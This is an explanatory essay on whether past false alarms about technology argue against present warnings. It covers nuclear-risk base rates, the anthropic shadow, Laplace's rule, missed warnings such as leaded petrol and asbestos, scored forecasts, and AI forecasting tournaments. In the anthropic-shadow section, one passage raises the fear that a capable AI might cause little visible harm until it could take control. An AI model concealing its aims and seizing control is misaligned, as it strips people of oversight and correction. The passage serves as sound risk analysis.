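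Both stories became public only years later, so there may be others that nobody has told. Radchenko points out an opposite bias, which is that historians gain attention by making a crisis sound more dangerous and can feel they are acting responsibly when they do.

These disagreements can greatly change an estimate of the yearly risk. President Kennedy reportedly thought the chance of war during the Cuban crisis was between one in three and even. If a crisis like that happens once in eighty years and has a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war, it adds about 0.4 percent to the average yearly risk. With a one in a thousand chance, it adds about 0.001 percent. Radchenko says it is impossible to put a number on something that did not happen. But anyone who calls the danger small or large has a rough number in mind, and the historical evidence is consistent with a very wide range of numbers.

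### Updating on eighty quiet years

The absence of nuclear war is easier to use as evidence because everyone agrees on it. The table shows how likely eighty years without nuclear war would be if the risk were the same every year.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 80 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 5% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

Suppose someone in 1945 thinks the yearly risk is either 0.1 percent or 2 percent and considers the two equally likely. A quiet eighty years has a probability of 0.999⁸⁰, or about 92 percent, at the lower risk and 0.98⁸⁰, or about 20 percent, at the higher one. After eighty quiet years, the probability of the higher risk should be

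(0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.92) ≈ 0.18

Belief in the higher risk therefore falls from 50 percent to about 18 percent. If we count from 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb and a nuclear war between two sides became possible, it falls to about 19 percent.

That change is real, but much of the danger remains. In 1945 this person would have put the chance of nuclear war in the next eighty years at about 44 percent. After eighty years without one, they would put the chance for the following eighty at about 20 percent. Someone who started 90 percent sure of the higher risk would still be about 66 percent sure of it.

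The table also shows that eighty years without nuclear war is very strong evidence against a yearly risk of 10 percent, and so against people like Snow and Morgenthau, who thought war was near and practically certain. But it hardly distinguishes a risk of 0.1 percent from one of 0.01 percent, because eighty years without war is very likely in both cases. It also gives little reason to fault a person who expected war "sooner or later" at 0.5 percent a year, since at that risk eighty years would pass without war about two times in three.

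The calculation treats every year as equally dangerous, but October 1962 was far riskier than October 1995, and a long run of calm years is poor evidence about how the next severe crisis would go. Radchenko thinks the world is probably safer now than in 1962, because communications are more secure and leaders can talk directly. The first hotline between Washington and Moscow was a response to the Cuban crisis, so fear of nuclear war has probably made nuclear war less likely. Warnings of nuclear war may therefore have helped to prevent it.

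The record for AI is much shorter. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and with the same two starting guesses, four years without a catastrophe would lower belief in the higher risk only from 50 percent to 48 percent. Even that drop is too large, because AI systems in 2022 could do far less than those of 2026.

### When nobody is left to look back

Nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could record that the optimists had been wrong. But if a technology had wiped out humanity in 1950, nobody would be alive to add it to a list of technologies that people were right to fear. Anyone who compiles such a list must therefore find that no technology has caused human extinction, however dangerous technology is. This distortion is called an observation selection effect.

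Tegmark and Bostrom's *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* corrected the safety argument for particle colliders to account for this effect. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) extended the idea to disasters that kill everyone only some of the time. Suppose 2,000 inhabited planets like the Earth each have an even chance of a giant volcanic eruption over a million years. The eruption happens on 1,000 of them and wipes out the inhabitants of 900, which leaves 1,100 inhabited planets, only 100 of them with an eruption in their past. The survivors would find eruptions on 1 planet in 11, although the true chance was 1 in 2, so their record would understate the chance of an eruption by a factor of 5.5.

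In general, if P is the chance of the disaster and Q is the chance that people survive it, the share of surviving worlds with the disaster in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The record then understates the danger by a factor of (1 − P + PQ)/Q, which grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that for events certain to kill everyone, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They call the region of the past that survivors cannot see the anthropic shadow.

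They were mainly concerned with natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and nearby exploding stars. They also say that the distortion shrinks when people have evidence from beyond the Earth, since astronomers can count explosions in distant galaxies that never threatened anyone here. They think the deep past usually offers little information about dangers that people create anyway. But their argument appears to support dismissing the record of survival, because if people could only ever have found that technology had not killed them, perhaps they can learn nothing from that finding.

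### The case against the shadow

The Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this conclusion is wrong. Thomas begins with the point that people should base their beliefs on the evidence they have, and that it doesn't matter in itself whether they could have had different evidence.

Thomas illustrates this with a man who finds ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has died of a heart attack, but this is almost no evidence for the diet, because the man went looking for people who were already 100. If he had picked ten young people at random and all of them had lived to 100 on the diet, that would have been good evidence for it. Believers in the anthropic shadow think humanity is in the first situation, but Thomas argues it is much more like the second.

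An example with made-up numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose people don't know whether their planet is dangerous, with a 1 in 2 chance of a giant eruption every million years, or calm, with a chance of 1 in 11. They begin with even odds. They then look back over ten million years and find one eruption. People survive each eruption with probability Q, which is again one in ten. The chance of one eruption in ten periods, with somebody alive to discover it, is

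10 × P × (1 − P)⁹ × Q

This is about 0.001 for the dangerous planet and 0.039 for the calm one, so the record favours the calm planet by about 40 to 1. Q multiplies both numbers equally, so the ratio doesn't depend on how deadly the eruptions are.

Someone who takes survival for granted then divides each result by the chance of surviving all ten periods, which is about 0.25 percent on the dangerous planet and 43 percent on the calm one. This gives 0.39 for the dangerous planet and 0.09 for the calm one, so the same single eruption now favours the dangerous planet by about 4 to 1.

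Thomas objects that this last step throws away evidence. Survivors on dangerous planets will usually find fewer eruptions than they should expect, but few people on dangerous planets survive at all, so life's long survival is itself strong evidence of a calm planet. He shows that these two effects cancel, and that with a long enough record people should expect eruptions at about the rate they have observed, just as someone who has tossed a coin many times should expect heads about as often as before.

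Thomas also imagines a woman on Mars, where nobody is in danger, who studies the Earth's history. She would have existed whatever happened on Earth, so the shadow doesn't apply to her, and she can treat the Earth's long survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. A man on Earth can know everything she knows. The only difference is that he knows he is the man on Earth and she knows she is the woman on Mars. Thomas sees no reason why that should change anyone's view of volcanoes.

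One step remains controversial. A disaster changes how many people will ever live, and philosophers disagree about whether people should treat their own existence as evidence about that number. Some of their theories would change the odds even in the Martian's case. Thomas thinks people should match their beliefs to the known chances, as they do with coins, without first settling what they would believe if they had no idea who they were. He accepts that others will dispute this, but his view seems more reasonable, because otherwise the man and the woman could share all their geological evidence and still disagree forever about how often a volcano erupts.

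Whether survival is counted as evidence can matter less in practice than one might expect from the philosophy. Tegmark and Bostrom's method, which avoids using survival as evidence, gives 95 percent confidence that events able to destroy whole regions of space happen less than once every 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas calculates that counting survival directly would raise the 2.5 billion years to 4.5 billion.

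If Thomas is right, people who argue from past false alarms may count human survival as evidence, but the strength of that evidence depends on how long the record is. Thomas discusses an estimate by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) based on the roughly 200,000 years that humans have existed. Surviving that long favours a yearly extinction risk of one in 100 million over a risk of one in 14,000 by about a million to one. But that applies only to natural dangers, which people have faced all along. Surviving eighty years with nuclear weapons is equally strong evidence only against a yearly risk of about 16 percent or more.

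### Disasters that leave survivors

Even if the anthropic shadow is real, it can't explain the absence of smaller catastrophes. A disaster that killed a billion people would leave billions of survivors who could record it. The Black Death killed something like a third of Europe's population, and historians know a great deal about it because survivors and their descendants kept records. Ćirković and colleagues mention the Toba eruption in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, which may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. Later archaeological work has cast doubt on that number, but people can still find ash from the eruption.

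The formula for the shadow gives the same answer. If humanity would have a 90 percent chance of surviving a nuclear war, Q is 0.9, and a risk estimate based on the record could be too low by a factor of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1. A yearly risk that looked like 0.5 percent might really be 0.55 percent, a trivial difference compared with the disagreement over how close the Cuban crisis came to nuclear war. Some people might prefer to count individuals instead of whole civilisations, since a war also reduces the number of people who can look back. For a disaster that killed half of humanity, the factor would then be at most 2.

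No new technology has suddenly killed a tenth of humanity, and people who warn about technology should take that evidence into account. It is also indirect evidence about extinction, because most dangers can cause disasters of different sizes. If engineered germs or nuclear arsenals were very likely to kill everyone, we would expect to have seen more events that killed millions.

This indirect argument is weaker for an all-or-nothing danger. If an atomic bomb could have ignited the atmosphere, smaller atmospheric fires would not have come first as a warning. Some people fear that a very capable AI would cause little visible harm until it was strong enough to take control. In that case, the lack of earlier disasters would be weaker evidence, though anyone who holds this view should be able to explain why previous AI systems would not try to take control and fail.

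### Laplace's rule of succession

If twenty technologies have caused no disasters, the base rate is zero, but it would be rash to conclude that the next one can't cause a disaster. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a way to estimate the probability in cases like this.

Suppose each new technology has the same unknown chance p of being disastrous, and that before seeing any cases we consider every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. The chance of n harmless technologies in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a long harmless run makes high values of p less believable. Averaging over all the values that remain gives the chance that the next technology is disastrous:

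∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. After 20 harmless technologies the answer is 1/22, or 4.5 percent, and after 50 it is 1/52, or 1.9 percent. Dossier's list of nine feared technologies gives 1/11, or about 9 percent. That is close to the 10 percent warning that Mueller used past false alarms to dismiss, if "disaster" means the same thing in both cases.

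But the rule's estimates are only as reliable as its starting assumption, or prior. Before the first case, when n is 0, the rule gives a 50 percent chance that a new technology will be disastrous. Hardly anyone would accept that estimate for a technology such as the bicycle. The table shows the results with other priors.

| Belief before seeing any cases | After 20 harmless technologies | After 50 |
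|---|---|---|
| Every value of p is equally likely (Laplace) | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| Values near 0 and 1 are more likely (the Jeffreys prior) | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| p is about 1%, believed as firmly as if from 100 earlier cases | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| An even chance that no technology can be disastrous, otherwise Laplace | 0.2% | 0.04% |

Different priors give results for 20 technologies that differ by a factor of more than twenty, even though they are based on the same cases. In the nuclear example, Laplace's rule applied to eighty years without nuclear war gives a 1.2 percent chance of one in the next year and about 50 percent over the next eighty. The person who considered only annual risks of 0.1 and 2 percent used the same history and reached 20 percent for the next eighty years.

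Laplace knew that counting past events was a poor substitute for understanding their causes. He applied the rule of succession to the sunrise, assumed that history went back 5,000 years, and got odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. He added that anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons would be far more confident than that.

The answer depends just as much on the reference class. If every patented invention counts, there are millions of harmless cases and the chance almost disappears. The rule gives one in four if the class includes only technologies that could plausibly kill billions of people, because there may be just two of those, nuclear weapons and engineered germs. The definition of a disaster matters as well. With d disasters among n technologies, the rule becomes (d + 1)/(n + 2), so counting leaded petrol and CFCs as the disasters in a list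 of twenty technologies gives 3/22, or about 14 percent.

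## Counting warnings and outcomes

To apply Laplace's rule, we need to know how many technologies there have been and how many of them caused a disaster. People who argue from past false alarms seldom count either. More often they tell a story. In 2024 the writer Scott Alexander published an essay about one such story, which he nicknamed the "coffeepocalypse". It came from a long online thread about kings and queens who feared that coffee houses would lead to revolution. Coffee turned out to be safe, and the writer of the thread thought AI would be too.

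Scott Alexander usually replies that people have also worried about things that did happen. One failed warning shows only that warnings can fail, which everybody already knew. He compared the argument to concluding that AI must be a kind of fish because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

He looked for a better argument behind the coffee story. Perhaps people who tell it mean that most technologies turn out well, but they also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. Perhaps they mean that the world has never ended, but hardly anyone thought coffee would end it. Or they may want to remind listeners of all the other failed warnings they have heard about. That would be reasonable if false alarms were more common than real dangers that people ignored, but he thought nobody had shown this and perhaps nobody could.

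A list of failures is only slightly better evidence than a single story if its compiler went looking for failures. Suppose two evenly matched armies can be compared in a hundred ways. A supporter of either army can easily name ten in which it is better, so those ten are almost useless for predicting the winner, while ten chosen at random would be of some use.

Scott Alexander admitted that people on his own side argue in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns about AI, likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms in September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had found this a helpful warning against being too sure that AI could never far surpass people. Then he noticed that it had the same form as the coffee argument, except that an expert had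 wrongly called something impossible, whereas a king had wrongly called something dangerous. The story is evidence only against people who are completely certain, since experts are sometimes right that something is impossible, as they were about perpetual motion.

### The cases that the lists leave out

To find out whether warnings are any good, we also have to count the warnings that came true and the technologies that nobody feared.

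| | Serious harm followed, or would have if nobody had acted | No serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| People warned | Leaded petrol, cigarettes, asbestos, date errors in payroll software | "Bicycle face", the end of work predicted in 1964 |
| Nobody warned in time | CFCs, which were on sale for over forty years before anyone connected them with ozone | Most inventions, including the zip and the ballpoint pen |

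Lists such as Dossier's come entirely from the top right of this table. The left side contains the missed warnings, some of which are well documented.

In the early 1920s researchers at General Motors found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. William Mansfield Clark, a chemist at the US Public Health Service, warned in 1922 that the additive could seriously threaten public health, and in October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that was making it. The next year the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the poisoning would come on so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Alice Hamilton, the leading American expert on industrial poisons, also objected. In 1926 a government committee found no good grounds for a ban,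 though it asked for more research. American regulators began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. By then there was good evidence that even low levels of lead reduce children's intelligence.

Warnings about tobacco are much older. In 1604 James I of England called smoking dangerous to the lungs, in a pamphlet that also complained about the smell and about copying foreign customs. He was right about the lungs, though the pamphlet reads like a moral panic. Smoking became far more common after the 1880s, when machines made cigarettes cheap. The German doctor Fritz Lickint published statistics linking smoking to lung cancer in 1929, but most doctors elsewhere took little notice until large British and American studies appeared in 1950. The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco killed 100 million people in the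 twentieth century.

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers. Under a microscope the particles looked sharp and jagged. Britain did not regulate the dust until 1931 and did not ban asbestos completely until 1999. The diseases it causes can take decades to appear, so people in Britain are still dying from them.

These three cases are as biased a sample as Dossier's nine, so only a count can show how often warnings come true.

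### An invented count

The numbers below are made up, but they show what a count could reveal.

| | Serious harm | No serious harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People warned | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Nobody warned | 10 | 130 | 140 |
| Total | 25 | 175 | 200 |

In this imaginary world, someone who collects only failed warnings finds 45 of them and no disasters, and so puts the base rate at zero. Adding the 15 warnings that were right raises it to 15 in 60, or 25 percent. Among the technologies that nobody warned about, the rate is 10 in 140, or about 7 percent. Three-quarters of all warnings are wrong, yet a technology that people warn about is more than three times as likely to do serious harm as one they don't.

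The result depends heavily on what counts as a warning. A thorough search of old newspapers and sermons might find a warning about every one of the 200 technologies, and the existence of a warning would then not help distinguish the technologies that led to catastrophe from those that didn't.

The psychologist Amy Orben has explained why such a search would find so many warnings, at least about media for young people. Her 2020 article opens with the paediatrician Mary Preston, who reported in 1941 that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Orben calls the pattern a "Sisyphean cycle", after the man in Greek myth who had to keep rolling the same boulder up a hill. A new technology becomes popular with children, and adults worry. Politicians then ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing,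 because they treat the new technology as unlike the last one and have little theory to carry over. Before their slow research reaches firm conclusions, a newer technology arrives and the public starts worrying about that.

Orben's account supports the view that alarm about new media is nearly automatic, but it also implies that the outcomes are harder to record. If people stopped worrying about radio because television came along, the end of the panic doesn't show that radio was harmless. Someone compiling a list of false alarms would need separate evidence that radio didn't harm children.

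### The dataset that people asked for

One writer in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good, grew tired of hearing that people always panic about technology. He couldn't find a dataset of past predictions of technological doom, so he publicly asked for someone to fund one. He suggested spending up to $20,000 on researchers to produce a spreadsheet in about two months.

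He wanted the spreadsheet to record whether several of the people working on a technology had thought it dangerous. He also wanted to rate how rigorous each warning was, based on whether it could have survived scrutiny at the time. He expected fears of bicycles and electricity to score badly on both.

The cases in the earlier sections suggest that the first variable would give mixed results. Physicists building the atomic bomb worried that it would ignite the air, and biologists splicing genes worried about new germs. Both fears turned out to be false alarms, at least for ordinary gene splicing. The companies that sold leaded petrol and cigarettes insisted that their products were safe, and the correct warnings came mostly from doctors and scientists outside the industry. These cases are too few to establish a rule, but makers who are worried may investigate the danger and take precautions,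 and makers with a product to sell have a reason to keep quiet.

Rigour would also be hard to score. The British forecast of 600,000 deaths from bombing was based on official data and arithmetic, and an assessor in 1937 might have rated it highly. The assessor could have found its weakness only by asking where the figure of 50 casualties per ton came from. But assessors today usually know whether a warning came true, and may judge it more rigorous if it did.

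Nobody seems to have built the dataset since. Pessimists Archive collects old fears but has no matching collection of warnings that were right. A partial count exists for health and the environment. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, writing for the European Environment Agency in 2013, described a review of 88 supposed false alarms that found only four were truly false alarms. In many of the others, the danger was real or the science was unsettled. But the reviewers were looking for cases where governments had regulated something harmless, so they also rejected warnings that no government had acted on. Some of those would ordinarily be called false alarms, so four in 88 is probably too low.

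### How often technology forecasts come true

Researchers have counted general technology forecasts more carefully than warnings. Most of these forecasts are predictions that something will be invented or widely used by a certain date, so checking them tests whether people can predict new technologies, and only indirectly whether they can predict harm.

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel assess the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, explains that eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?" (short for "What were they thinking?"). About 45 percent of the forecasts counted as accurate,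 meaning that their average rating was "Okay" or better. The experts were impressed by the forecasts that businesses would use computers everywhere and that satellites would broadcast directly to homes. They gave their lowest ratings to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

About 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in the other fields. Albright thinks this is because the cost of computing was already falling steadily in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend.

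Kahn and Wiener expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. They also gave a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser calculates that these odds mean a probability between about 17 and 83 percent, so they must have thought each of the first 100 more than 83 percent likely. If so, they were badly overconfident, though they also said the book did not try to predict any particular aspect of the future.

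The largest of these projects began as work for the Pentagon. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) summarises a 2012 study in which the analyst Carie Mullins and her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and managed to check 1,055 of them. Forecasts were more accurate when they were based on numerical trends rather than opinion, and when they were short-range rather than long-range. Experts were good at predicting whether something would happen but worse at predicting when.

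The team counted a forecast as successful only if it missed the date of the event by no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. Something predicted in 1990 for the year 2000 therefore had to happen between 1997 and 2003. If it happened in 1995, the forecast failed, just as it would have if the event had never happened. Fye and others scored 310 forecasts by this rule in an earlier round of the project. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 38 percent of those that looked up to ten years ahead succeeded, and only 14 percent of those that looked further.

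Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, then applied the same rule to 423 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, on subjects that also included population, energy and the economy. Forecasts of more than 20 years were no less accurate than ten-year forecasts. The rule may be part of the reason, because it allows a 30-year forecast to be off by nine years and a ten-year forecast by only three. Events were as likely to come earlier than predicted as later, which is some evidence against the idea that forecasters always expect too much too soon.

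Kott and Perconti, who both held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, found a much higher success rate. They took 81 forecasts about military technology in 2020 from five sources, including a novel, published between 1991 and 2000. Ten senior army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about gathering and processing information averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright found a similar difference.

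Their test was fairly lenient. A forecast counted as entirely true if any technologically developed country had a fully tested version of the system, even if no army used it. They also left out vague statements. But they put cautious forecasters at a disadvantage by removing qualifications, so that "it is possible, if research goes well" became "it will be available".

Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes a study he commissioned while helping to run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He wanted forecasters who had not become famous for being right, so he chose the three best-known science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The consultancy Arb Research collected about a third of their non-fiction and scored the predictions in it that looked at least 30 years ahead.

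| Forecasts | Number scored | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's list for 2000 | 100 | An average rating of "Okay" or better | about 45% |
| Fye and others, up to ten years ahead | 310, including the next row | Within 30% of the predicted interval | about 38% |
| Fye and others, more than ten years ahead | | The same | 14% |
| Military technology in 2020 | 81 | A working version anywhere, with partial credit | 76% |
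| Asimov | 52 | Clearly right, leaving out unclear cases and near misses | 44% |
| Clarke | 277 | The same | 47% |
| Heinlein | 60 | The same | 32% |

Arb also rated how difficult each prediction was. Of the difficult ones, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Clarke 14 of 24, but Heinlein only 1 of 17. Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky concludes that the three together were mediocre but far from hopeless.

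### Doubts about the scores

The success rates in the table run from 14 to 76 percent, and much of that range probably comes from the scoring. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) found it hard to learn much from such studies. (He worked for Open Philanthropy, which had paid for Mullins's second study.) Many old forecasts are too vague to check. A 1964 panel expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, which is true or false depending on how reliable they have to be. A 1980 report predicted a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000. That is easy to check, but the actual number was about 6.1 billion, so a strict scorer would mark a rather good forecast wrong.

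A score of 45 percent is also hard to judge, because scores depend on how difficult the questions are. Anyone can get 100 percent by predicting that the world's population will stay above 5 billion. Researchers seldom know how well an ordinary educated person, or a simple extension of past trends, would have done on the same questions. Muehlhauser adds that forecasters rarely said how confident they were. A forecaster who is right half the time is well calibrated if they gave each prediction a 50 percent chance, but overconfident if they gave each one 90 percent. He also noticed that people on both sides of the argument over long-range forecasting mostly rely on anecdotes, as people do with the coffee and Rutherford stories.

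The programmer Dan Luu thinks Karnofsky was too generous, because near misses should count as wrong. If we count everything that Arb found unclear or nearly right as wrong, the scores fall to 35 percent for Asimov, 40 for Clarke and 28 for Heinlein. That is too strict, because some of those predictions were merely unclear, so a strict reader's scores would probably lie between these and the original ones. Luu also found that some of the answers marked right were hardly predictions, such as a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting.

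Other readers thought Arb had scored too harshly. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. A commenter on Karnofsky's article pointed out that the scorers had marked this wrong, although Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth twelve years later. *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* describes a small test in which Spicer had a language model find and score the predictions in one article by Asimov. The model gave the same score as Arb to 7 of the 10 predictions that both had found.

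Scorers disagree widely about how accurate the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions have been. He has claimed that 86 percent were right. Luu took a list that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited to support that claim, read each prediction literally, and found 4 of 59 correct, or 7 percent. Volunteers who assessed Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2009 judged about as many true or weakly true as false or weakly false.

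Luu also scored other well-known futurists, and none got more than about 10 percent. He thinks they failed because they applied one big idea to everything and knew little about the subjects they discussed. The people he found more accurate, such as Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, understood their own industry in detail. But he picked these better forecasters from memory, so he may have remembered them because they were right.

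### Optimists and pessimists

Many of the failed predictions in these studies were optimistic. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. Pessimists have made equally bad forecasts. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* in 1968 by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and he later changed the text to "the 1970s and 1980s". Luu looked briefly at other pessimists, without scoring them systematically, and thought they had done no better than the optimists.

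So a poor record for long-range forecasting is equally a reason to doubt confident predictions of disaster and of safety. In 1926, a committee found no good grounds to ban leaded petrol, and that finding was also a forecast.

The success rates don't apply directly to warnings, because a warning about a machine nobody has built yet can come true only if the machine arrives and then does harm. If such machines arrive on time 45 percent of the time and a quarter of those do serious harm, the warning has about an 11 percent chance of coming true on time. Henderson's warning in 1925 only had to be right that the lead was harmful, because leaded petrol was already on sale.

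All of these studies start from written forecasts, so they miss whatever nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their own work, and say that failing to foresee a technology is as serious as wrongly predicting one. A dataset of warnings would have the same gap. It could include Molina and Rowland's 1974 warning about CFCs, but someone would have to search separately for harms that nobody had warned about, such as the damage CFCs were already doing in the decades before 1974.

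## The record of forecasts about AI

Studies that score old technology forecasts cover little of modern AI, which has its own forecasting record. That record includes predictions about what AI would be able to do and predictions about the harm it would cause. The two kinds need to be judged separately because a forecaster can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Early dates for thinking machines

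In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, which was 29 years after the deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". The same year, the British statistician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" before the century ended. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected that researchers would largely solve the problem of AI within a generation.

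The website Boys Who Cried AI lists 37 forecasts of this sort, the earliest from 1958. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction, which is soon enough to excite people, though the forecaster may have retired by then.

These failures are a good reason to distrust predicted dates. They are weaker support for the argument from past false alarms, because most of the forecasters, including Simon, were looking forward to the machines they predicted. People who doubted AI also made mistakes. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

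People who run AI companies still predict advances too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public claims about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five, and only one had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90 percent of code by then. Five claims is a tiny sample, and a collection of the loudest predictions will consist mostly of bold ones.

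### The tournament of 2022

A test is fairer when researchers choose the questions and the forecasters before anyone knows the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, or superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests on short-range questions.

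The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in teams that mixed the two. In the last stage, each team read another team's arguments. The organisers could not reward a correct forecast of human extinction, so they also rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

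The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. For a disaster in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were about 2 percent and 12 percent. For extinction from any cause, they were 1 percent and 6 percent. Few participants changed their minds after months of debate, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

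In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with people chosen because they disagreed: 11 AI sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median member of the worried group gave 25 percent. By the end the figures were 0.12 and 20 percent. The groups were much closer about the next thousand years, and both thought there was a substantial chance that AI would lead to something very bad in that time. So part of the disagreement was about how fast events would move and how long people would have to respond.

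By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score it reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score it reached on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
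| The score it reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. They are far from independent, because language models improved at all four tasks for much the same reasons. The combined evidence is therefore much weaker, although each result favours the experts' view.

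The participants underestimated some technologies but were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually did. Over all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual members of both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue.

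### How forecasters fell behind

Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress after the tournament. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including some of his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He reports that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less.

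| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, in hours of human work | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
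| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more bullish than most, and people had accused him of believing company hype. He gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he guessed that the pace would settle between the old trend and the new one, but the faster pace continued. He also misjudged how test scores rise. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a model that has gone from 2 to 4 percent should next go from 10 to 20 percent in the same time, and he had expected something more like 10 to 12.

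Progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven in September 2026, almost 30 years earlier than that, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important problems. Simon and Newell's prediction that a computer would prove an important theorem had come true more than half a century late.

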